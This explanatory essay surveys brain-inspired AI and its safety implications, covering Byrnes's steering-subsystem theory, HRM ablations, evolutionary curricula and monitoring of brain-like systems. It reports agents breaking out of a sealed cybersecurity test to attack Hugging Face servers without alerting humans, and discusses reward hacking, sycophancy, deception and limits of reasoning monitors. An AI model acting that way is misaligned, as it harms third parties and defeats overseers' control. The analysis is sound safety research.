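In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into AI, but that general methods that make better use of growing computing power keep outperforming these attempts. The examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, recommends learning as one of these general methods, so the essay does not dismiss everything that resembles the brain.

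Transformers are the best recent evidence for that view. Their design takes little from the brain beyond the basic artificial neuron, and they improved enormously as developers added data and computation. In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that language models were still very poor at some reasoning tasks and lacked common sense, and argued that words had only statistical meaning for them. The 2026 paper lists solving open problems in mathematics among such models' achievements, and acknowledges that scaling may well continue to bring gains. AI made that progress without a body or the animal-like foundations that Zador and colleagues considered so important in 2022.

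This record doesn't prove that scaling will close the other gaps. The internet supplied trillions of words to learn from, but nobody has a comparable amount of data on what hands feel as they cook. A method from neuroscience that learned more from each example could also improve with extra computing power, and Sutton's argument would then support using it.

Zador and colleagues say that AI will need new architectures whether the current approach levels off in three years or in fifteen. That range is so wide that almost no near-term result could count against their prediction. A better test is whether a particular brain-inspired design outperforms a conventional one now.

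### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues presented a design that seemed to do that. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is loosely based on the idea that the brain processes information at different speeds. A fast, low-level module works on the details, and a slow, high-level module updates an overall plan. The two modules take turns until the model produces a signal to stop.

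HRM has 27 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model. Its developers reported a score of 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark after training on just 1,000 tasks. Each puzzle in the benchmark shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A high score from such a small model looked like progress on the data gap, and posts about it on X drew more than 4 million views.

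ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). According to the summary in *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, HRM scored 32% on them, which was impressive for its size but not a record. It scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize then ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see how much it matters:

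- **The two-speed hierarchy** made little difference. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well, with a gap of about 5 percentage points according to *ARC-AGI and Small Models*.
- **The outer loop** mattered much more. HRM feeds its result back through the whole model several times and refines it, and this helped especially during training. The original paper had said relatively little about it.
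- **Training on the test puzzles' own examples** accounted for most of the performance. HRM gained little from practice on other puzzles.
- **Altered copies of the training puzzles** were essential, but 300 copies of each were enough, where the original paper had used 1,000.

The third result most weakens the claim about reasoning. HRM receives a code that identifies each puzzle and must train on that puzzle's examples before it can attempt an answer, whereas a person can start solving an unfamiliar puzzle straight away.

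Later work supports the result about the hierarchy. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model kept the repeated refinement but used a simpler, smaller network, and its paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites ablations by both Jolicoeur-Martineau and the ARC Prize team as evidence that the two modules are not the main reason for HRM's performance. The paper treats HRM as a single module run repeatedly, and reports changes that raise HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%.

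HRM's outer loop resembles the brain in one broad respect, since the cortex is full of loops. But programmers have long improved answers by repeating a calculation, so the loop is weak evidence that neuroscience contributed anything. The loop's success also complicates the argument that recurrence was a mistake engineers copied from the brain, because it shows that recurrence can work well for refining the answer to a puzzle even though it worked badly for reading long sentences one word at a time.

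To show that inspiration from the brain helped a system, its developers therefore need not only a good score but also a test in which they replace the brain-like part with an ordinary one, keep the size, training data and computation the same, and find that performance falls. VOneNet's designers ran tests of this kind on its model of V1. Even if performance falls, the part may work because of sound engineering that someone could have developed without studying the brain, as the translation researchers did with attention.

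## How brains set goals and whether AI could copy it

Engineers have borrowed mainly architectures and learning rules from the brain. In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered both and could now learn more from the brain's training signals, which determine what a system learns to do. The essay builds on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Recordings from animals support parts of Byrnes's general theory of the brain, but the theory doesn't rest on comparing artificial networks with recordings.

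### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. One, the learning subsystem, consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum (a deep region that helps select actions). Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain. It starts nearly blank, much like an artificial network with random weights, so at first it produces little of use. With experience it builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work.

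The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes set most of its rules, which change relatively little during life. Byrnes gives examples of these rules in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. When the body is cold, the steering subsystem causes goosebumps. When the body is short of food, the subsystem causes hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for finding food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain.

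The rewards are the most important part for AI. The cortex has a similar structure in squirrels and children, but a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a child learns to talk because their steering subsystems reward different things. Survival would be a useless reward, since an animal that failed to survive couldn't learn from it. Animals instead get rewards along the way, for things like food, warmth, play and company.

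A fixed rule can't depend directly on what the cortex has learned, because genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent what. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own sensory processing. For vision, it has the superior colliculus, which quickly detects motion, faces and threats. A mouse runs when a dark shape grows overhead, as a swooping bird would, because a brainstem circuit links that sight directly to escape.

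### How a fixed instinct can respond to a joke

Marblestone describes the shame of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The unpleasant feeling presumably comes in large part from the steering subsystem, which has no representation of scientists, admiration or status. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, since innate drives somehow have to respond to concepts that each person learns.

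Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of predictors called thought assessors. Each one takes input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying, fleeing or getting goosebumps. Another predicts how rewarding a thought will be overall. There could be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, mostly in and around the striatum.

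Byrnes has worked out laughter in the most detail. The innate rule is roughly to laugh at mild signs of danger when nothing suggests serious trouble, and researchers have found circuits for this in rats by tickling them. Suppose a father tickles a baby in a high chair. The baby's steering subsystem detects a harmless attack and triggers laughter. Meanwhile, some neurons in the cortex respond to the father's playful voice and others to the chair. The laughter assessor receives both signals and has to learn which one predicts laughter. A simple learning rule would do:

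predicted laughter = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α · (actual laughter − predicted laughter) · xᵢ

Here x₁ is 1 when the baby hears the voice, x₂ is 1 when the baby is in the chair, and both weights start at zero. If α is 0.5, the first tickle raises both weights to 0.5. The next time the baby sits in the chair without hearing the voice, the assessor predicts 0.5 but no laughter follows, so the chair's weight falls to 0.25 and the voice's stays at 0.5. After many such experiences, the voice's weight approaches 1 and the chair's approaches 0.

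Years later, a colleague tells a joke about a disaster that turns out to be harmless. By then the assessor has learned from thousands of situations, and the joke activates patterns in the cortex that have often come before laughter. The assessor sends the steering subsystem a strong prediction that laughter is likely, with no information about the joke itself. If the steering subsystem detects no real danger, it triggers a laugh. The laugh also serves as a training signal, from which the learning subsystem learns to treat the colleague and the situation as playful and safe.

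The assessor's prediction helps cause the reaction it predicts, so a wrong prediction could confirm itself. The steering subsystem's own senses have to override the assessor often enough to correct it. Shame should work similarly to laughter, but its innate trigger is much less clear.

### Evidence from mice, birds and flies

Marblestone cites several findings in support. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues published a catalogue of the cell types in the mouse brain, distinguished by the genes active in each cell. A disproportionate number of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if a general learner needs few specialised parts and a large set of innate rules needs many. But these areas also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which might require many kinds of cell even if they did nothing to train the cortex.

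Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard studied loneliness in mice. Mice find isolation unpleasant. They seek company, and socialise more than usual when they find it. The laboratory found one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that is active during isolation and another that is active when mice are reunited. The mice needed touch to satisfy the drive. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found other neurons in the hypothalamus that combine an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. These studies are strong evidence that the steering subsystem contains social drives, at least in mice, but they don't show how a drive comes to respond to a learned concept.

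Songbirds provide better evidence on that point. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. According to Mineault and colleagues, its dopamine neurons signal whether each note sounds better or worse than expected, and the signal comes from areas of the cortex that learned the older bird's song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these signals largely disappear, so it performs the song without changing it. The bird therefore has a reward that depends on something it learned. However, a thought assessor is supposed to learn by predicting an innate reaction, and the songbird results don't identify one that taught the bird to judge its song.

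Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind signals to its own part of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. So even a small brain can use many separate training signals, as Byrnes's theory requires.

In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman also proposed a computer model of how infants could learn a complex concept from a simple innate cue. In the model, infants start with a detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the infant can learn to recognise hands from the examples the detector labels. If the infant also has an innate face detector, and people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the infant can then use hands to learn which way people are looking.

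Together, the findings make a good case for innate social drives, multiple training signals and rewards that depend on learning. The idea that thought assessors are a general mechanism is still conjecture, as are proposals about their location and number and about any specific circuit for human shame or compassion. Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated, and expects that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

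### Copying the drives behind kindness

Byrnes proposes that researchers work out how human social drives produce kindness and then build an equivalent into AI. The system would need a simple steering subsystem, something like thought assessors, and rewards that lead it to develop concern for others as it learns. The proposal matters most if future AI learns more like a brain than like today's language models, which Byrnes expects in *My AGI safety research* (2026). Marblestone accepts that if language models turn out to be enough, the theory has little to offer AI safety.

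Geoffrey Hinton has suggested something similar. A baby can strongly influence its far more capable mother because of her maternal instinct, so perhaps people could influence a more capable AI in the same way. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's theory could turn this idea into a research programme, though still a speculative one.

People have these drives and still do terrible things, so developers would again have to copy selectively. Mineault and colleagues, for example, would leave out aggression, the pursuit of power and sycophancy. Byrnes's hypothesis suggests that the good parts could be difficult to separate from the bad. It centres on a "compassion / spite circuit", a few connected groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is meant to explain both kindness and ill will.

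The wish to be liked may come from the same brain circuit as compassion. In an earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes compassion as wanting another person to feel pleasure, and the drive to be liked as wanting that person to feel pleasure when thinking about us. In his account, the circuit responds strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is probably thinking about us, so one mechanism produces both drives. In a chatbot, the second drive would look a lot like sycophancy, so if Byrnes is right, a developer who copied the circuit to get compassion might also get flattery.

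In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes also connects the reward behind sympathy with dehumanisation. If I feel bad when another person suffers, I can stop the feeling by helping them or by no longer seeing them as someone whose suffering counts. An AI system given a similar reward could therefore learn to disregard suffering instead of helping.

### Which recordings would test the theory

Most of the recordings used to score or train artificial networks come from the cortex, which belongs to the learning subsystem, so they contain little direct information about the circuits that Byrnes wants to copy. Speech implants do not record from those circuits either. fMRI can image the hypothalamus, but its resolution is too coarse to separate small groups of neurons in a structure about the size of an almond.

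A high similarity score is also weak evidence that a model and the brain learned by pursuing the same goal. Mineault and colleagues describe a study in which features from a model trained to predict the next word and features from one trained to translate German into English predicted brain activity equally well. The listeners were hearing English podcasts and spoke only English, so their brains had not learned by translating German.

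A better test would be to record from both subsystems while an animal learns. Researchers could teach isolated mice that a tone means company is coming. If Byrnes is right, some neurons in the striatum should start to respond to the tone, and the loneliness circuit in the hypothalamus should then respond to their signal. Blocking the connection between the two areas should stop the tone from affecting that circuit, but touch should still affect it. If the hypothalamus responded to the tone just as strongly with the connection blocked, this version of the theory would be wrong.

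Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Mineault and colleagues recommend mapping the connections from the cortex to dopamine areas, to find where learned rewards come from. They would start with flies and mice, for which researchers have the best tools. Researchers would then have to show that people have the same circuits, and after that, that the circuits produce kindness in a machine.

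### Hunger as a model of lasting control

Anthony Zador makes a related argument, without relying on thought assessors, in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026). The article begins with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each supposedly sealed off from the others. The agents broke out and began to communicate, and about 700 joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but went back to work when another agent urged it to continue. Almost none of the agents tried to alert a human.

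Zador concludes that the agents knew the attack was wrong but didn't care. In the essay's terms, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and cares if the fact changes what it does. By this definition, the agent that objected may have cared briefly, but it lacked a concern strong enough to survive pressure from another agent. Zador attributes such failures to developers training language models mostly on text, then rewarding good behaviour in a final round whose effects others can easily undo.

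Hunger is much harder to remove. A person can skip lunch to finish a report, but no argument will make the hunger go away for good. Zador argues that a small set of wants like this keeps control over a much larger and more intelligent system, and that AI needs something similar.

Hunger also has a limit built in, because food becomes less rewarding as the body gets what it needs. A simple version of such a reward is

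reward = |target − level before| − |target − level after|

Suppose the target is 10 and a meal adds 3. At a level of 4, the meal earns a reward of 3. At a level of 9, it overshoots the target and earns −1. Mineault and colleagues think drives like this would probably stop an AI from turning the whole world into paperclips, as in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make them. That seems too optimistic for a very capable system, which could still go to extreme lengths to make sure its supply never fell below the target.

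The comparison with hunger has other weaknesses. A drive can keep controlling behavior and still cause harm when circumstances change. Some researchers blame the obesity epidemic on plentiful, very tasty food combined with a reward for eating that never fully switches off. People have also developed drugs that reduce appetite, so an intelligent system can weaken its own drives if it understands them well enough. And if developers gave an AI the wrong drive, the drive's durability would make the mistake harder to correct.

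*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes a way to give AI agents a lasting drive. One component, the id, influences what the agent keeps pursuing, and a separate one, the ego, does the reasoning and chooses actions. The results of those actions feed back into the id. The drive can change what the agent attempts, but an outside authority decides which actions may go ahead. This is sensible because safety then doesn't depend on the drive alone, although agents can escape outside controls, as they did at the start of the Hugging Face attack. The paper doesn't test the combined system.

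### Raising AI through the stages of evolution

Developers could try to recreate the process that produced human drives instead of copying the drives themselves. Mineault and colleagues, including Zador, call this an evolutionary curriculum. It is a general idea from biology and requires no brain recordings.

The plan starts from the small size of the genome. Specifying every connection in a human brain could take up to 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, so it holds less than a hundred-thousandth of that. It therefore has to contain general rules for growing connections rather than a list of them. Mineault and colleagues call this limit the genomic bottleneck. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory reports that Zador wondered whether the bottleneck might be part of what makes people intelligent.

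Zador and Alexei Koulakov have turned the idea into an algorithm. A small network, g, generates the weights of a large one:

weight from unit i to unit j = g(label of i, label of j)

If a layer connects 1,000 units to another 1,000, it has a million weights. A version of g with 5,000 weights could produce them all, so each generation would pass on only 5,000 numbers, too few to preserve every quirk of the network's training data. Mineault and colleagues hope that this limit will remove what they call alien errors, such as labelling a cow as a camel because it is standing on sand.

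Like the series of embodied Turing tests, the curriculum would follow the order in which abilities evolved, with later stages for predators and rivals, cooperation and tool use. Developers would use gradient descent instead of waiting for random mutations, and each generation could inherit what the last one had learned. A simple calculation shows why stages might help. Finding one correct sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices could take 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million. With four known waypoints along the way, the search splits into five stages of four choices each:

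5 × 2⁴ = 80 attempts

The saving depends on developers knowing the right waypoints and recognizing when a system has reached one. This is fairly easy for walking but much harder for trustworthiness.

Mineault and colleagues expect the curriculum to help with goals because animals constantly have to balance several at once. A thirsty zebra, for example, has to weigh its need for water against the danger of crocodiles in the waterhole. When developers add several goals together in one loss, one often dominates the rest. Through the social stages, Mineault and colleagues also aim for what they call AI domestication, in which AI and people have enough in common to cooperate, as dogs and people do.

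The comparison with dogs is only partly reassuring, because people bred dogs over many generations and were more intelligent than them throughout. Training stages with predators and rivals could also teach an AI system to deceive and attack, since those abilities help animals survive. The tests that Mineault and colleagues propose would check whether the systems recognise cows on beaches and balance risks as animals do. Passing them wouldn't show that the systems care about people.

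Mineault and colleagues also disagree with Byrnes about how much is innate. They think genes often give the brain a rich head start in learning, whereas Byrnes thinks most of the brain starts almost blank. If Byrnes is right, developers need to get the rewards right and can leave the rest to learning. Otherwise, they may also have to reproduce some of the brain's initial wiring, and copying human rewards into an ordinary network might not produce human values.

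### A different body and a more capable mind

Even an exact copy of the human reward circuits could lead to different values in a machine, because learned rewards depend heavily on the environment. A songbird has an innate drive to match its tutor, so a bird with a different tutor learns a different song. Isolated mice need touch to satisfy their drive for company, and human laughter may start with tickling. An AI system without skin, parents or a childhood would need substitutes for all of these, and small differences in the substitutes could change what its thought assessors learned. Mineault and colleagues add that human rewards change over a lifetime and between social situations, so there isn't one fixed set to copy.

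Greater capability could break the mechanism in other ways. Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligent AI. A thought assessor is only reliable for thoughts like those it learned from, and a system capable of much stranger thoughts would have unfamiliar ones more often. A system that could edit its own code might also change its rewards directly, whereas the mother in Hinton's example can't switch off her maternal instinct.

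Human-like drives may not be necessary. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. On this view, developers only need to make sure that a system behaves safely in situations where a failure would be disastrous. That would be a much smaller task than reverse-engineering the hypothalamus to reproduce compassion, provided they can identify those situations and test the system in them. If they can't, Byrnes's approach is more attractive, because a system that cared about people might behave well even in situations nobody had foreseen.

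## How more capable brain-like systems would change AI safety

Brain-like AI is AI with an architecture or learning method modelled on the brain, regardless of how it scores on measures of similarity to the brain. None of today's most capable systems fits that description, so the first question is whether brain-like AI will ever overtake language models. The debate relies almost entirely on forecasts and general ideas about the brain, and very little on recordings.

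### The forecast

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI). Byrnes defines AGI as a system that can carry out large projects without human help, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue. People can do this, so some algorithm can too, and Byrnes expects researchers to eventually find one like the brain's, which would build a model of the world, plan with it and learn from rewards.

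Byrnes concludes, mainly from evidence about the human cortex, that a fairly simple learning algorithm remains to be discovered. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building it fit in a small genome. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees fairly recently, yet humans used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do.

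Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks this brings quick progress until models reach roughly the limit of existing human knowledge, and that progress then stalls. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model trained on text without grammar would not invent grammar.

Byrnes also proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, then give the trained model several textbooks on the subject. A student's brain would change as she worked through the books for weeks, while the model's weights would stay fixed. The model would therefore have to process all the unfamiliar ideas from scratch each time it produced a word. Byrnes predicts that it could never do original work in the subject, though nobody has run the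 experiment.

Byrnes expects superintelligence within about two years of a brain-like system first doing anything impressive, with at most 30 person-years of research in between. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but going far beyond that level takes little more. He guesses that superintelligence will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

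### The results of 2026

*Foom & Doom 1* uses the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody has found. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's language models to prove a generalised version of the hypothesis. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

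In August, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models were still not better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have produced a flood of results. Two months later, OpenAI released 372 papers at once, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports a candidate framework for quantum gravity among November's results.

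Language models have also become good at solving problems in unfamiliar environments. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a system has to explore a new environment and discover the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

None of this meets Byrnes's definition of AGI. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But the results count heavily against another prediction in the essay, that language models will remain research tools like search engines and code editors. A model that can prove the Riemann Hypothesis might also help to discover how the cortex learns. Byrnes doubts this, but adds that it would make little difference, because the greatest danger would begin after the discovery.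 Such help would still affect when the discovery happens.

Byrnes repeated the forecast on 4 December 2026, still describing the cortex's learning algorithm as more powerful than language models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AGI could be near even if it needs a new approach. The essay lists milestones on the way to today's models, and the gaps between them shrink from decades to about two years. This is weak evidence that progress is accelerating, because people tend to remember more of the recent steps. Still, brain-like AI is plausible enough to plan for, including systems that combine it with a language model.

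### Learning after the tests are over

Many researchers see deployed models' inability to keep learning as a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But this limitation also lets developers release exactly the model they tested. The conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, static model.

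A brain-like system would keep learning. In Byrnes's example, it might know nothing about cryptocurrency when first asked about it, then spend a day reading and understand the subject better than any expert. If a test showed that the system couldn't attack a power grid, that result could be out of date a week later. Copies of the system would also learn different things, so testing one would provide less evidence about the others.

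Language models already have a limited substitute, which is to write notes for later use. *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines a model that can take in a million tokens at once. If each task needs 500,000 tokens, the other 500,000 are free for notes. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of notes, would fill that space in

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

The essay suggests that the developer may have a new model ready by then. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers whether such methods will be enough for any practical purpose and gives reasons for doubt, including the difficulty of finding the right information in a long text.

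Notes have a clear advantage for safety, because an inspector can read them, delete them and test the unchanged model again. A developer might reasonably prefer them even if changing the weights worked somewhat better. A system whose weights change would need repeated tests, limits on how much it learns between tests, and a saved earlier version to restore. Continual learning could also improve safety, since a mistake that someone corrected on the job might stay corrected.

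### Reasoning that nobody can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI system can check it for problems. For instance, the agents' messages during the Hugging Face attack showed that at least one had recognised the harm. The reasoning is readable largely because the models learned from human writing. But the written reasoning can leave things out, and it could become harder to follow if developers rely more on training by reward.

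A brain-like system might do most of its thinking in activations. It could still talk, but its explanations might be as incomplete as a person's account of how to ride a bicycle. Monitors that read what it says would have much less information about its thinking.

Researchers could try to detect lying by decoding a brain-like system's activations, but they would need examples in which they already knew the system was lying, and they would have to keep retraining the detector as the system learned. They could easily record every unit, but that might not reveal how the system worked. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied standard neuroscience methods to complete recordings of a simulated chip, and the results did not adequately explain how the chip processed information.

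An AI built on the design that Byrnes attributes to the brain might be easier to monitor in one way. Each of its thought assessors would predict a specific reaction, so engineers would know what its output meant. A monitor could log which plans the system expected to be rewarding. The log wouldn't show why the system favored a plan, but it might help people decide when to look more closely.

### Training runs too small to regulate

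Rules based on training compute assume that dangerous systems need enormous training runs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need less than a thousandth of that:

2 × 10²⁵ / 1,000 = 2 × 10²²

A run of that size would be 500 times below the threshold. Byrnes thinks that one gaming graphics processor might be enough and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system. In that case, governments would gain little from knowing where the big data centres are.

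These figures come from Byrnes's own view of what the brain computes, and *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't defend them in detail. A commenter on the essay argues that early versions would be much less efficient, so someone with a large cluster would build a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor. The earlier system would probably be big enough for existing rules to cover.

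The commenter also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero, using standard deviations of human skill at Go. A skilled player is about 2 above the median, and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5, which leaves a gap of 5.5. AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 for every tenfold increase in computation, so the commenter estimates that it needed 30 to 300 times as much to cross the gap. For future AI, the commenter expects only about 1.2 per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held throughout, the extra computation would be

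10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times

Even if a gaming processor could train a system as good as a skilled human, training a strongly superhuman one might still require a data centre, unless the algorithm also improved.

Running the systems takes hardware as well. If each copy needs one processor to think at human speed, a million copies need a million processors. Rules on training compute might miss the first brain-like AGI, but rules on who operates large clusters could still limit how many copies ran in one place. The cluster rules would be less effective against copies spread over many stolen or rented machines. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies.

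### Rewards chosen too casually

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be dangerous by default. He thinks that unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough first, it would deceive people and not care whether they lived or died. He argues that a system that learns from rewards wants whatever its developers reward, and that it won't care about others unless those developers work out how to make it do so. Researchers now tend to choose rewards that produce a high score or an impressive demonstration.

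Suppose a company rewards a system for every customer complaint that gets closed. A language model has already learned from many examples of people handling complaints, so it will probably try to solve the customer's problem. A system that had learned only from the reward would have no such habit, and would close complaints without reading them if it discovered that it could.

The difference could be smaller in practice. The commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that nearly any approach to AI can mix imitation with learning from rewards, so a brain-like system that also learned from human text might pick up some human habits. But the Hugging Face attack showed that such habits are not a reliable defence.

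Developers can adjust a language model's behaviour in the final rounds of training. In a brain-like system, the innate drives of the steering subsystem would shape learning from the beginning and throughout use, so a poor choice of drives would be harder to repair. Reviewers could read the code for those drives before training began, but they would also have to work out what goals the system would learn from them, which is much harder.

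### Mistakes that people can anticipate

Mineault and colleagues hope that neuroscience could produce AI with a human-like intelligence, which people are used to dealing with. A driver knows that fog makes it hard for other drivers to see a cyclist, but not that a strange pattern on a sign might confuse a car's vision system. Workplaces also have defences against human error, such as checklists and second opinions.

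Some of these defences would work less well on copies of one system. If three reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in only 1 in 1,000 cases, whereas three identical copies could all miss it in 1 in 10. A system with familiar human faults may also still be unsafe.

Nor does AI need brain recordings to make more human-like mistakes, since ordinary training had that effect on the vision networks in *Scaling Laws*.

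### Which neuroscience would make AI more capable

Mineault and colleagues organise their proposals with a framework DeepMind introduced in 2018, which divides AI safety into robustness (responding safely to unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people mean) and assurance (being able to check that the system works as intended). Some of the proposals aim instead to simulate the mind, which could help with all three.

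They prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, which raises the question of what each of their eight proposals would add to capability if it worked.

| Proposal | Intended benefit | Likely effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Robustness | Moderate: more reliable robots, cars and drones |
| Build embodied digital twins | Simulation | Moderate to large: better control of bodies |
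| Build detailed biophysical models | Simulation | Small at first, potentially very large |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Simulation, assurance | Large: better reasoning is the aim |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | Small so far; could help AI learn from fewer examples |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Specification | Large: trains agents to move, compete and use tools |
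| Infer the brain's loss functions | Specification | Depends on the function: curiosity speeds learning, compassion may not |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Assurance | Small, though understanding a system helps engineers improve it |

All eight approaches could make AI more capable, and at least three could do so drastically. The preference for approaches that improve safety without adding much capability therefore rules out more of them than a reader of the list would expect. Mineault and colleagues do acknowledge that some ways of studying and copying neural systems could increase risk.

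Byrnes is more worried about the overlap. Researchers trying to replace language models with something more powerful often describe their work as improving "robustness", "controllability" or even "interpretability". Byrnes thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken, and that they will persuade regulators too. Harmless-looking papers could also matter later, because once someone understands the outline of how the brain learns, engineers who get stuck can search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the missing details.

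One way to judge a project's risk is to ask whether it would give developers an ability that they couldn't get more easily in another way. Training vision networks on neural recordings wouldn't, since adversarial training already makes networks harder to fool. If Byrnes is right about how powerful the cortex's learning algorithm is, working it out would give developers a major new ability. So would building brain models detailed enough to reveal the algorithm, even if their purpose is to make a finished emulation that would be safer than other AI.

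Research on social drives does better, because developers can already make capable systems without compassion. Byrnes works on those drives, and Mineault and colleagues also want to study them, so the two sides agree on part of the list. They disagree mainly about how dangerous the rest is. If language models reach AGI first, the capability neuroscience adds will matter less, but some of its safety benefits may matter less too.

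### Likeness in representations, architecture and motives

People who hope that brain-like AI will be safe, and people who fear it, are often talking about different kinds of likeness.

| What resembles the brain | How to check | What it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Compare activations with recordings | Predicting what a system notices or confuses |
| Architecture or learning method | Examine the design and remove parts of it | Predicting how fast and from what it learns |
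| Motives | Test what it does when its interests conflict with other people's | Predicting whether it will use its abilities to do harm |

Byrnes argues that competence doesn't produce kindness, even in a human brain, and uses people with severe psychopathy as an example. Their cortex has the same general structure as anyone else's, and they learn in much the same way. They recognise faces and understand stories, so recordings of their visual and language areas would probably resemble other people's, but they may feel little compassion.

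The other kinds of likeness can also occur separately. Brain-tuning brought two speech models' activations closer to the brain's, but the models were still transformers. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has a two-speed design based on the brain, but that design gave it no drives beyond solving puzzles correctly.

A company that calls its system "brain-like" should have to say in what respect. A high score for predicting recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a visual area, gives a regulator no information about the system's motives. A brain-like learning method is a reason for more testing, because the system could learn rapidly without any of the social drives that restrain most people.

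### What would signal a change

Byrnes warns that brain-like AI may look unimportant until a couple of years before superintelligence, or less. Anyone watching for it would have to follow small laboratories and academic papers as well as the leading companies. Several developments should cause concern:

- A system that learned without imitating human text does useful intellectual work that language models can't do.
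- A learning rule from neuroscience beats the usual methods with the same data and computation, and its lead grows as the system gets larger.
- The computation needed for some ability falls a hundredfold in one step.
- A theory of the cortex leads to a simulation that does something practical. According to Byrnes, existing simulations are toy models with no modern practical use.
- Developers release systems whose weights change during use, or that reason mostly without words. Either would weaken current safety practices even if the system were otherwise an ordinary language model.

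If language models founded and ran a billion-dollar company without human help, they would meet Byrnes's own standard for AGI, and the main reason to expect brain-like AI to overtake them would no longer hold.
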